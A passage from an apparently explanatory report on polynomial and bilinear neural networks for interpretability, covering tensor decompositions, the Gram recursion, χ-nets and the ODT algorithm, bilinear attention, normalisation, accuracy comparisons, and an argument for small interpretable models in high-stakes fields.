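They divide the input into N parts, such as patches of an image, and describe each part by M numbers. The output is a weighted sum of all the products that take one number from each part, so its coefficient tensor has Mᴺ entries. A shallow network has one hidden layer, in which each unit computes a weighted sum for every part and multiplies all N sums together. This gives a CP decomposition of the coefficient tensor, with one term per hidden unit. A deep network multiplies the parts in pairs, forms weighted sums of the results, multiplies those in pairs, and so on. This corresponds to a hierarchical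 Tucker decomposition, which is a tree like the one above.

An example shows where the gap comes from. Let there be 16 parts, u₁ to u₈ and v₁ to v₈, with ten numbers each, and let the output be a product of eight dot products:

(u₁·v₁)(u₂·v₂) … (u₈·v₈)

A deep network needs 80 multiplications for the dot products and seven more to combine them, while a shallow network needs at least 100 million hidden units. This follows from arranging the function's coefficients in a matrix with a row for each choice of one entry from every u and a column for each choice of one entry from every v. The result is the identity matrix with 10⁸ rows, which has rank 10⁸. Each shallow hidden unit contributes a matrix of rank one, so at least 10⁸ units are needed to reach that rank.

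Cohen and colleagues proved that if the weights of a deep network of polynomial size are drawn from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 a shallow network needs exponential size to compute the same function, or even to approximate it. Earlier results of this kind had shown only that such functions exist, not that they are typical. Cohen and colleagues also compared networks of intermediate depth and found that the size needed to make up for removed layers grows double exponentially with the number removed. *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017) describes the advantage of depth in these networks as exponential and "complete", meaning that it holds for almost all weights.

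The result is weaker for ReLU. *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (Cohen and Shashua, 2016) adapts the method to networks with ReLU and the usual max or average pooling. Only some deep networks of this type need exponentially large shallow equivalents, whereas almost all deep networks built from products do, so by this measure the product networks make better use of depth.

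The theorems don't transfer directly to a stack of bilinear layers. In Cohen and colleagues' networks, a product uses each part of the input once, and a shallow unit can multiply all N parts together. A bilinear unit multiplies only two factors, so a single bilinear layer cannot compute x₁³x₂, however wide it is. The theorems also concern what a network with random weights can express, and training may well produce weights with much simpler structure.

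### The Gram recursion

Many calculations on a tensor reduce to inner products, which are found by multiplying matching entries of two tensors and adding the results. The inner product of a tensor with itself is its squared norm, a measure of its overall size. For the three-layer example, computing an inner product directly would take 8 × 10¹⁶ multiplications per output. The Gram recursion, which Dooms and colleagues used in 2025 and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues later wrote out in full, computes the same result from the tree.

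For a single layer, the inner product between the symmetrised tensors of hidden units h and m is the formula from the one-layer method:

½[(lₕ·lₘ)(rₕ·rₘ) + (lₕ·rₘ)(rₕ·lₘ)]

The dot products work because the layer's inputs are separate coordinates at right angles. In the second layer, the row lₕ is a set of weights on the first layer's outputs, and those outputs are tensors that may overlap. Let G be the Gram matrix of these tensors, with entries Gₚ_q = ⟨Tₚ, T_q⟩. The inner product of two weighted sums of them is then

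⟨Σₚ lₕₚTₚ, Σ_q lₘ_qT_q⟩ = lₕGlₘᵀ

A hidden unit multiplies two such sums, and the inner product of two tensor products is the product of the separate inner products. So the one-layer formula remains valid if lₕGlₘᵀ replaces lₕ·lₘ, and likewise for the other three dot products. The recursion goes as follows:

1. Start at the input with G equal to the identity matrix.
2. For every pair of hidden units, compute Eₕₘ = ½[(lₕGlₘᵀ)(rₕGrₘᵀ) + (lₕGrₘᵀ)(rₕGlₘᵀ)].
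3. Replace G with DEDᵀ, which is the Gram matrix of the layer's outputs, and repeat from step 2 for the next layer.

After the last layer, the sum of G's diagonal entries is the squared norm of the whole network's tensor. The inner product between two different networks is computed the same way, except that lₕ, rₕ and the first D come from one network and lₘ, rₘ and the second D come from the other. The formula that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues print omits the factor ½. This omission changes the norm but not a cosine, where the factor cancels.

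In the example y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₁x₂, the symmetric matrix for y₁ has a single nonzero entry, 1, and the one for y₂ has two entries of ½. Their squared norms are 1 and ½, and they don't overlap, so after the first layer G has rows (1, 0) and (0, ½). The second layer has one hidden unit with l = (1, 0), r = (0, 1) and D = 1. Here lGlᵀ = 1, rGrᵀ = ½ and lGrᵀ = 0, which gives

G = ½(1 · ½ + 0 · 0) = ¼

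Writing out the tensor confirms this. The term x₁³x₂ has four possible orders, each with coefficient ¼, and 4 × (¼)² = ¼.

In the network with 128 inputs and 256 hidden units per layer, each round of the recursion takes about 55 million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second.

The recursion has a gap, however. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately, because averaging over all orders of the network's input indices would destroy the tree. Layer-by-layer averaging can miss cancellations that appear only when the layers are combined. Suppose the first layer computes y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂² and y₃ = x₁x₂, and the second layer computes

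y₁y₂ − y₃² = x₁²x₂² − x₁²x₂² = 0

This network outputs zero for every input, but the recursion gives it a squared norm of ½ + ¼ = ¾. A positive norm therefore doesn't prove that a network's output is ever nonzero, although a norm of zero does prove that its output is always zero. Running the network once on random numbers shows which is the case, apart from rounding errors, because a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is nonzero at a randomly chosen input with probability 1. Two deep networks that compute the same function can likewise look different when compared using this norm, if their layers divide up the computation differently.

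### χ-nets and the ODT algorithm

Dooms and colleagues analysed deep networks using an architecture they call the χ-net, short for "Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network". It is built like Pearce and colleagues' digit classifiers, but with a stack of bilinear layers between the embedding and the unembedding.

A deep stack of products needs a way to control the size of its numbers. If the layers have no constant terms, doubling the input of a three-layer stack multiplies its output by 2⁸ = 256. Networks usually divide each vector by its own length, but this is not a polynomial operation. Dooms and colleagues instead divide by an average taken over many inputs. After training, this average is a fixed number, and they merge it into a neighbouring weight matrix. The network therefore remains an exact polynomial up to the final conversion of scores into probabilities.

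The coordinates between two layers, a connection that Dooms and colleagues call a bond, are arbitrary, because the next layer can undo any invertible change to them. Researchers can therefore choose better ones. A natural choice would be an SVD of each layer, which ranks directions by the size of the layer's weights, but size within one layer can be misleading. Take

y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = 10x₂², followed by the output y₁² + 0.001y₂²

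The whole network computes x₁⁴ + 0.1x₂⁴, so y₁ matters more than y₂. An SVD of the first layer alone ranks them the other way, with singular values of 1 for y₁ and 10 for y₂, because the first layer's weights don't show that the second layer gives y₂ very little weight.

Dooms and colleagues propose an algorithm that takes the whole network into account. It is called ODT after its three steps: orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation.

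Orthogonalisation starts at the input and works upwards, flattening each layer's tensor into a matrix, as in the one-layer method, and factoring it as RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. Q becomes the new layer, and R moves into both inputs of the next layer. In the example, the new first layer computes z₁ = x₁² and z₂ = x₂², and the output becomes z₁² + 0.1z₂². By the end, the Gram matrix at every bond is the identity, and only the unembedding still contains differences in size.

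Diagonalisation works downwards from the output. For each bond it calculates a matrix that measures how strongly the rest of the network, above that bond, uses each direction. At the top this matrix is UᵀU, where U is the adjusted unembedding. If H is the matrix above a layer with tensor A, the matrix below it is

H′ⱼₙ = Σᵢ Σₘ Σₖ Aᵢⱼₖ Hᵢₘ Aₘₙₖ

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the new coordinates, and its eigenvalues are the squares of their contributions to the whole tensor. For the bond in the example, the matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), so the contributions are 1 and 0.1, in the right order. Both inputs of a symmetric layer give the same matrix, so one calculation per layer is enough. Up to this point, the network computes exactly the same function.

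Truncation then removes the directions with the smallest contributions. Dropping z₂ in the example changes the tensor by about 10% of its norm. For a stack of m layers, the full tree has 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1 bonds, counting copies. If truncation removes at most a fraction ε²/(2ᵐ⁺¹ − 1) of the squared norm at each bond, the new tensor differs from the old one by at most a fraction ε of its norm. With three layers and a tolerance of 10%, truncation can remove about 0.07% of the squared norm at each bond.

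This guarantee applies to the tensor as a whole and doesn't translate easily into accuracy. For a particular input, the output error can be as large as the tensor error multiplied by the lifted input's length raised to the power 2ᵐ. With three layers and a lifted input of length 2, that factor is 256. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the network's loss for later work.

Running time grows with the fourth power of the width and linearly with the depth. Memory is the tighter limit, because orthogonalisation requires storing each layer's full tensor. At width 256, each tensor has about 17 million entries, and doubling the width multiplies that number by eight.

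### A house-number classifier

Dooms and colleagues tested χ-nets on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 digits cropped from Street View photographs of house numbers, which they converted to greyscale. They compared χ-nets with ReLU networks of the same depth:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A linear model reached only 23%, so products provide nearly all the accuracy that ReLU adds here. In the table, χ-nets trail ReLU networks by a small but steady 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points, and a χ-net needs four layers to match a ReLU network with two. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims equal accuracy, and Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues advertise interpretability "without compromise" in *Introducing χ-nets*, a poster about the project. They also found that ReLU networks kept improving with more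 passes through the training data, while χ-nets sometimes did not, so the gap could widen when data is scarce.

They then applied ODT to the three-layer model, which has 256 dimensions at each internal bond. Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not lower accuracy, and removing about 90% lowered it only slightly. They also calculated an effective dimension for each bond, a count in which weak directions carry little weight:

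| Bond | Layer-by-layer SVD | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Analysed one at a time, the layers seem to use much of the available space. Only the global calculation shows that most of the directions they use hardly affect the output. The constant explains part of the difference, because it takes up so much of the norm that it lowers the ODT figures. Without it, the effective dimension is about 14 at every bond, still far below the SVD figures.

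The first two layers mostly add up patterns from the embedding, some of which look like edges and others like rough digits. This is because interactions with the constant make up about 90% of the norm of these layers' interaction matrices, and multiplying by a constant is a linear operation. The third layer does most of the multiplication of one pattern by another.

This near-linearity let Dooms and colleagues easily turn the last layer's eigenvectors into pictures. They found the eigenvectors for each digit and traced them back to the pixels through the linear part of the earlier layers. The top eigenvector for each digit looks like a typical example of it. The second often picks out its most distinctive stroke, and eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues tend to match strokes that would turn the digit into another. For a 5, one such stroke closes the top and makes it look like a 9. They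 also explained how the network classified a 3 that resembled a 9. The strongest positive contribution came from a feature for 9, but many small negative contributions kept the score for 9 just below the score for 3.

This experiment is a weak test of whether deep networks are readable, though. Going from one layer to three raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, and the trained network used its extra layers almost linearly. The pictures depend on this near-linearity, because tracing an eigenvector back linearly ignores products in the earlier layers. This shortcut would work less well on a task that needs several rounds of multiplication, and Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to contain interactions across layers that are harder to interpret. Even in this model, the last layer's interaction matrices are dense, with many patterns interacting at once.

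As ODT removed more dimensions, the loss dipped at about 90% before rising sharply. Dooms and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations, and that removing the whole tail helps.

### When a new description is better

ODT replaces one description of a network with another, out of infinitely many possible descriptions. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general standard for choosing among them. The standard applies to any kind of network and has two criteria for judging an explanation.

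The first is faithfulness. An explanation must describe each component in enough detail that someone could rebuild it to within a chosen tolerance. Matching only the network's final outputs is not enough, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different methods. The second is length, measured in bits. Among explanations that are faithful enough, the shortest is best.

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate this with a small linear classifier that has 64 inputs and four outputs, two for kinds of animal and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each component or connection. Describing the classifier as a single matrix takes 2,096 bits. A version with a shared intermediate step, which feeds both the animal part and the colour part, takes 1,824 bits. If the colour part doesn't need the shared step, cutting that connection reduces the total to 1,744 bits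 and separates the two tasks. They use the term "compressive refinement" for a change that shortens the description without altering the function.

A shorter description may still be harder to understand. The framework therefore also counts the difficulty of explaining the components to a person, and a refinement is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds in difficulty. Nobody has an objective way to measure this difficulty. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to structures people find easy to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If the code ranks descriptions the way people do, any compression guarantees a better explanation. Whether a given code does this has to be tested, and the paper contains no experiments with people.

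Splitting a network into simpler parts can also create too many connections to follow. The paper cites a theorem that every efficiently computable function breaks down into a manageable number of pieces with few inputs each. The theorem shows that such a decomposition exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it in a trained network.

By this standard, the first two steps of ODT are safe because they leave the function unchanged, and the error from truncation can be measured. The framework also explains the problem with layer-by-layer SVD. Gauderis and colleagues point out that any method that simplifies each component in isolation will miss regularities that span several components. They name tensor networks as one route to automating the search, but the evidence they cite for it is early, and some of it is the χ-net work itself.

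### What stays hard

The tree lets us calculate with a deep polynomial using little computation, but reading the polynomial term by term is still a lot of work. In the residual network above, two layers produced six terms. Each further layer adds the square of the current number, so three layers give 42 terms, four give 1,806 and five give more than three million. These totals count only the combinations of layers and would be larger if they also counted individual inputs.

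Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, apparently ran into this problem in 2022. A commenter under *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* wrote that Redwood had done similar experiments without publishing them, and linked to a podcast that mentions the work. Riggs replied that Redwood seemed to have split ordinary networks into terms of different order, and that the number of terms had grown exponentially. He thought the same approach would also fail on multilinear transformers. This account is second-hand, and Riggs said he had only searched the linked page for two keywords.

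Some questions are hard for any method. For a single bilinear layer without biases, the largest output over all inputs of length 1 is an eigenvalue. With two layers, the same question is NP-hard. The proof uses cliques, which are groups of points in a graph that are all connected to one another. Finding the size of the largest clique, ω, is a standard NP-hard problem. Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 that 1 − 1/ω is the maximum of

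2 Σ xᵢxⱼ

where the sum runs over all connected pairs and the xᵢ are non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Now set xᵢ = yᵢ². The condition on the xᵢ becomes the condition that y has length 1, and the sum becomes a polynomial of degree four in y. Two bilinear layers can compute it, with a first layer that squares each input and a second that has one hidden unit per connection. For a triangle, the maximum is 2/3, so ω = 3. A fast method for finding the largest output of every two-layer network would therefore also find the largest clique in every graph. *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009) collects many results of this kind, including for the tensor versions of eigenvalues and rank.

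NP-hardness describes the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Upper bounds are also still easy to compute, since no output can exceed the norm of the tensor when the lifted input has length 1. But these bounds can be loose: for the triangle, the Gram recursion gives a norm of √6, or about 2.45, nearly four times the true maximum.

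## Building transformers from products, and what it costs in accuracy

The networks in the last section take in one vector, such as an image. A language model also uses attention layers to move information between tokens, and it repeatedly rescales its vectors to keep the numbers in a workable range. In a standard transformer, neither step is polynomial, so replacing only the MLPs with bilinear layers lets researchers analyse each of those layers exactly, but not the whole model.

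### Why softmax attention is not polynomial

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Within a head, each token i has a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head computes these three vectors by multiplying the token's residual-stream vector xᵢ by three weight matrices. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. Softmax converts the scores into weights:

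aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

The head's output at token i is the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, and the table of weights aᵢⱼ is called the attention pattern. In a model that generates text, a causal mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so the output at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones.

The attention scores are polynomials of degree two, with one factor from xᵢ and one from xⱼ, but softmax turns them into weights that are not polynomials. For two tokens with scores s and 0, the first weight is eˢ/(eˢ + 1), which rises with s but always stays between 0 and 1. No polynomial can equal this weight, because every non-constant polynomial is unbounded.

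The exponential has a power series, 1 + s + s²/2 + s³/6 + …, which *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) uses to rewrite softmax attention as a recurrent process that takes in tokens one at a time. But the series is infinite, like the one for GELU, and the division in softmax remains.

A commenter on *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* suggested keeping the nonlinearities and changing the arithmetic. In max-plus arithmetic, taking the larger of two numbers replaces addition, and ordinary addition replaces multiplication. ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is then a sum of two terms, and contractions still work. Riggs agreed that contractions would work, but said his group's recent work depends on tools from ordinary linear algebra, such as cosine similarity. He guessed that the switch would make models harder to interpret.

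### Multiplying two patterns

Bilinear attention does for attention what the bilinear layer does for the MLP. It computes two sets of scores and multiplies them:

aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)

The second query and key have their own weight matrices. Squaring a single set of scores is simpler, and it is the special case in which the two sets of matrices are the same. Here is how one token might weigh three others:

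| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second score | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Bilinear weight | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Softmax of the first scores | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is an average of the values, whereas bilinear weights can have any size and either sign. The head subtracts the value of token 2 and gives token 3 no weight, because token 3's first score is zero even though its second is high. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) makes a similar point about another design without softmax, where attention can no longer be read naturally as selecting or averaging values.

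Each term in the output has five input factors: two from the queries, two from the keys and one from the value. The query factors come from xᵢ and the other three from xⱼ. Bilinear attention is therefore a polynomial of degree five, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues state. The causal mask doesn't change the degree, because it only multiplies weights by 0 or 1. Rotary position embeddings, a common way to encode word order, don't change it either, because they rotate each query and key by an angle that depends only on its position. A bilinear layer after the attention doubles the degree to ten, and twelve such pairs of layers reach a degree of 10¹², so this polynomial too has to stay in factored form.

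### Cost and sequence length

Let N be the number of tokens and d the head size, the number of entries in each query, key and value. Computing the softmax scores takes N² dot products with d multiplications each, and applying the attention pattern to the values takes another N²d multiplications. The total is about 2N²d per head, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of multiplications.

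Bilinear attention allows a cheaper order of calculation for long texts. Multiplying out the two dot products gives

(qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ) = Σₛ Σₜ (qᵢₛ q′ᵢₜ)(kⱼₛ k′ⱼₜ)

The first bracket on the right depends only on token i and the second only on token j. Let q̃ᵢ be the list of all d² products of an entry of qᵢ with an entry of q′ᵢ, and define k̃ⱼ in the same way. The weight is then a single dot product, q̃ᵢ·k̃ⱼ.

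For example, take q = (1, 2), k = (3, 1), q′ = (2, 0) and k′ = (1, 4). The two scores are 5 and 2, so the weight is 10. The lists of products are (2, 0, 4, 0) and (3, 12, 1, 4), and their dot product is 6 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 10.

The output at token i can now be written as

Σⱼ (q̃ᵢ·k̃ⱼ)vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼk̃ⱼᵀ) q̃ᵢ

The matrix in brackets has d rows and d² columns and doesn't involve i, so a program can compute it once and use it for every token. Building it takes Nd³ multiplications, and using it takes another Nd³. With a causal mask, the program keeps a running total and adds one term per token. Softmax doesn't allow this shortcut, because the exponential of a dot product can't be written exactly as a finite sum of products of query and key terms.

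The new order needs fewer multiplications than softmax when 2Nd³ is less than 2N²d, which means N > d². Riggs derives the same condition and applies it to a head size of 128, which he takes from the language model DeepSeek-V3. Since 128² = 16,384, the crossover is at about 16,000 tokens. He gives this correctly as 1.6e4 in his formula but writes 1,600 in the next sentence, apparently dropping a zero. The new order would need about ten times as many multiplications as softmax at 1,600 tokens, and about 1/61 as many at a million tokens.

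Memory use also has a crossover, at 8,192 tokens. The running matrix holds 128³ (about 2.1 million) numbers per head, however long the text is. When generating text, a softmax head stores 256 numbers for each earlier token, 128 for the key and 128 for the value.

For many uses, d² products per token is still too many. According to *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention* (2026), exact polynomial attention of degree p needs about dᵖ numbers per token, which is impractical for real models. The paper describes BASED, a model that compresses the queries and keys before multiplying their entries. Compressing 128 entries to 16, for instance, would reduce the number of products from 16,384 to 256. BASED also has a separate attention mechanism for nearby tokens.

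### What the product pattern gives up

The formula that reduces the computation in bilinear attention also limits the rank of the attention pattern. The pattern is the product of an N × d² matrix and a d² × N matrix, so its rank is at most d². Riggs notes that a softmax pattern can have rank N. The limit starts to matter when N exceeds d², which is also when reordering the multiplication starts to save computation. For d = 128, every row of the pattern in a text of more than 16,384 tokens is a linear combination of the same set of at most 16,384 rows.

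This holds for a pattern without a causal mask. A table of ones has rank 1, but masking everything above the diagonal leaves a triangle of ones, which has full rank. In a masked model, the limit applies to the information later tokens can receive from earlier ones. Whatever the head passes on from the first half of a text has to fit into the running matrix.

Bilinear attention is also worse than softmax at singling out one token among many. Suppose one token has a score of 10 and a thousand others have a score of 1. Softmax's exponential gives the first token 89% of the total weight. Squaring the scores gives it only 9%, because its squared score is 100 and the others add up to 1,000. A bilinear head can compensate by learning scores near zero for irrelevant tokens, but softmax can pick out the right token even when the other scores are well above zero.

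Bilinear attention may be less accurate than softmax attention. According to *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, no method whose computation grows linearly with text length matches softmax in accuracy on downstream tasks. Bilinear attention belongs to this family even when a program uses a slower order of multiplication, because the linear-time order computes the same function.

### Normalisation

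Networks built from products need tight control over the size of their numbers. Doubling the input to a ReLU layer without biases doubles its output, but doubling the input to bilinear attention multiplies its output by 32.

Transformers usually keep sizes under control with a normalisation step before each layer. A common choice is RMSNorm, which Llama, Mistral and other language models use. It divides a vector with w entries by its root mean square,

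r(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_w²)/w)

and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. (Implementations add a small constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) The learned weights cause no trouble, because *Flash normalization* (2024) merges them into the next weight matrix. The division can also wait until after that matrix, since W(x/r) = (Wx)/r. But r is different for each input, so it can't become part of the weights.

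In a bilinear layer, both factors contain x/r, so

D((L(x/r)) ⊙ (R(x/r))) = Bilinear(x)/r²

Since r² is a quadratic polynomial, the normalised layer is a ratio of two polynomials. For the layer that computes x₁x₂, the ratio is 2x₁x₂/(x₁² + x₂²), which equals 12/13 at both (3, 2) and (6, 4).

This causes little trouble when analysing a single layer. Riggs points out that rescaling the input of a bilinear layer leaves each weight's share of the output unchanged, so the eigenvectors keep their meaning and only the overall size of the output varies. Rescaling becomes a problem when the network adds the layer's output to the residual stream, because r then affects how much the layer contributes relative to what is already there.

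Normalised attention is harder to handle. Each term has two factors from xᵢ and three from xⱼ, so normalising the inputs divides the term by r(xᵢ)²r(xⱼ)³. The odd power leaves a square root, so the result isn't even a ratio of polynomials. The square roots also don't combine into one common factor, because each token j has its own r(xⱼ).

Riggs's models use RMSNorm. In a comment under his post, he wrote that RMSNorm can be treated as a tensor network and that a colleague's forthcoming work would explain how. Tracking numerators and denominators separately would work for bilinear layers, but the square roots in attention would need some further idea. The models also normalise each query and key, which Riggs concedes isn't a tensor-network operation. Apart from a fixed scale, every attention weight becomes a product of two cosines. This keeps the weights from growing too large but requires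 dividing by four more square roots. He thinks that composability is a matter of degree and that only a small part of the model falls outside the framework.

Other researchers have avoided input-dependent division, at least in small networks. χ-nets, for example, divide by a fixed average. This limits the size of the values that typical inputs produce, but an unusual input can still produce very large ones.

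Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues leave out normalisation between the layers of a two-layer, attention-only language model. Just before the unembedding, they divide every token's vector by the root mean square of the first token's vector. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so this divisor depends only on which token comes first. It has at most 4,096 possible values, one for each token in the vocabulary. For any first token, the model's scores are therefore exactly a polynomial divided by a constant.

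The division also leaves the ranking of possible next tokens unchanged, because it rescales all their scores equally. However, it comes after both attention layers, so it does not stop numbers from growing between them, which would be a bigger problem in a deeper model.

Leaving aside the final conversion of scores into probabilities, the models in this line of work compare as follows:

| Model | Attention | Normalisation | Polynomial throughout? |
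|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers (Pearce and colleagues) | None | None | Yes |
| χ-nets (Dooms and colleagues) | None | Fixed average after training | Yes |
| House-number classifier (Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues) | None | None | Yes |
| Two-layer language model (Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues) | Bilinear | One number from the first token | Apart from that number |
| Language models with bilinear MLPs (Pearce and colleagues) | Softmax | Depends on the input | No |
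| 500-million-parameter language models (Riggs) | Bilinear | RMSNorm, plus queries and keys | No |

The models that can be analysed exactly from end to end are small, and most classify images. Evidence that products can compete with standard components in language models comes mainly from the last two rows, where part of each model isn't polynomial.

### Accuracy with bilinear MLPs

Replacing only the MLP with a bilinear layer reduces accuracy very little. In Shazeer's 2020 comparison, the bilinear layer outperformed ReLU, GELU and the original GLU, which uses a sigmoid gate.

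Pearce and colleagues measured the cost more directly. They trained six-layer transformers with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories, using three kinds of MLP. One of them, ReGLU, is a gated layer with ReLU in place of Swish. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better:

| Condition | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
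| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

A loss of 1.337 corresponds to choosing among e¹·³³⁷, or about 3.81, equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.321 to choosing among about 3.75. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but each pass took longer, and with equal training time the advantage nearly disappeared. Pearce and colleagues conclude that bilinear layers have little disadvantage when data is plentiful. They warn that faster code could change the result, since SwiGLU's extra time depends partly on its implementation. They also write that the results held at every size they tried, but they give figures only for this one.

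They also converted an existing model. Swish has a more general form with an adjustable number β:

Swish_β(z) = z σ(βz)

SwiGLU normally uses β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the function is just z/2. The layer is then bilinear, and D can absorb the factor of ½. Lowering β gradually removes the gate:

| β | Value at z = 2 | Value at z = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | −0.54 |
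| 0 | 1 | −1 |

Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million. The loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with β left at 1, as if the model were choosing among about 5% more equally likely tokens. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped. The conversion used one graphics card and about 0.013% as much data as the original training. They tried only one schedule for β.

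This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a bilinear model without training one from scratch. But the converted model has different weights and may do some things differently, so an analysis of it doesn't necessarily apply to the original. The conversion also kept TinyLlama's softmax attention and normalisation.

The χ-nets in the last section came within about two percentage points of ReLU networks on images of house numbers. Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues tackled harder image-recognition tasks with MONet (2024), short for "multilinear operator network", and reported results on a par with modern architectures. These image results don't show how well products can replace softmax attention in language models.

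### Accuracy with bilinear attention

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that bilinear transformers perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks, and cite four works. Sharkey's note contains no experiments, the paper on χ-nets reports tests on image classifiers, and Pearce and colleagues kept softmax attention. Of the four, only Riggs trained language models with bilinear attention, so the claim depends on his blog post.

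Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, one for each combination of MLP (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear). He counted how many batches of text each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0, which is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. Models with bilinear attention needed slightly more batches, and the model with both a bilinear MLP and bilinear attention needed about 4% more than the standard model.

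Several details make the 4% figure less certain:

- Bilinear attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which gave those models about 10% more parameters. With equal numbers of parameters, the gap might be wider.
- Softmax attention ran much faster, because it had an optimised routine for the graphics card. Riggs set this aside and treated every step as taking the same time.
- Smaller models, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, did much worse with products than with standard components.

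Riggs doesn't think the last point shows that products work better as models grow. He had adapted code that others had tuned to train a softmax model of that small size as fast as possible, so any other design started at a disadvantage at that size.

As a fairer comparison, Riggs used the same code to test differential attention, a published method that also uses extra query and key matrices. It reportedly needs about 36% fewer training tokens than ordinary attention, but in his runs it did about 100% worse. He suspected poor settings, a problem of scale or a mistake in the code. If a published improvement can fail that badly, a 4% difference between two other designs could easily come from the setup as well.

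Overall, he estimates that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. This range is a personal judgement that allows for such problems, not a calculation from repeated runs. With one model per combination, there is no way to tell how much the results would vary between random starting points.

The runs show that a language model of this size can train stably and reach a respectable loss with products in place of both softmax and Swish. This was uncertain beforehand, because repeated multiplication can quickly make numbers grow very large. However, the normalisation steps that made it possible are the part of the model that isn't polynomial.

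These results can't show what happens at larger sizes. Predicting that would require a scaling law, which researchers get by training models of increasing size and fitting a curve to the results. A 4% gap at 500 million parameters could stay at 4%, or it could grow by four percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, reaching 12% at 50 billion.

Loss is also averaged over all tokens, so a loss target can hide weaknesses in particular skills. For example, to find a name that appeared once, thousands of tokens earlier, a head has to single out one token among many, and softmax has an advantage at this. Few tokens in ordinary web text depend on this skill, so a model could be bad at it and still reach a loss of 3.0.

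Bilinear attention may not be the best polynomial design. Riggs calls it the "2nd-dumbest" option, after simple squaring, and expects that much more efficient ones exist. He thinks layers that multiply three or more linear functions would probably learn more per step but use more memory or time.

### The case for smaller models

Riggs doubts that anyone would use multilinear models for the most capable general systems if the models turned out to need 50% more resources. He argues in *Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes* (2026) that they would still be worth building.

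The argument starts from how much harm a mistake does. When a model writes a mathematical proof that a computer can check, a wrong answer only wastes some time, so an unreliable model that nobody understands is acceptable. In medicine, banking or the control of an electric grid, mistakes do serious damage, and buyers should be willing to pay for a model they can inspect and debug. These jobs are also narrow, and Riggs puts typical medical-imaging networks at 10 to 150 million parameters, far fewer than a general language model has.

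At that scale, developers can afford even a large loss of efficiency. Riggs claims that fully interpretable models would support an industry worth billions of dollars even if they were ten times less efficient. His market estimate is a guess, but all the experiments in his earlier post, including four models larger than those medical networks, cost about $500 in computing time. Ten times that is still a small sum for a company that makes medical products. Developers could also train a large general model, then distil one of its skills into a small multilinear network.

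Riggs expects regulation to help once such models exist, because lawmakers can more easily demand a safer product if someone already makes it. He gives two American examples. In 1987 the American College of Radiology introduced voluntary accreditation for mammography. Only half of the providers applied, and half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992. In 1982, after seven people died from Tylenol capsules laced with cyanide, the Food and Drug Administration required tamper-evident packaging within two months. It could act so quickly because manufacturers already knew how to make the packaging.

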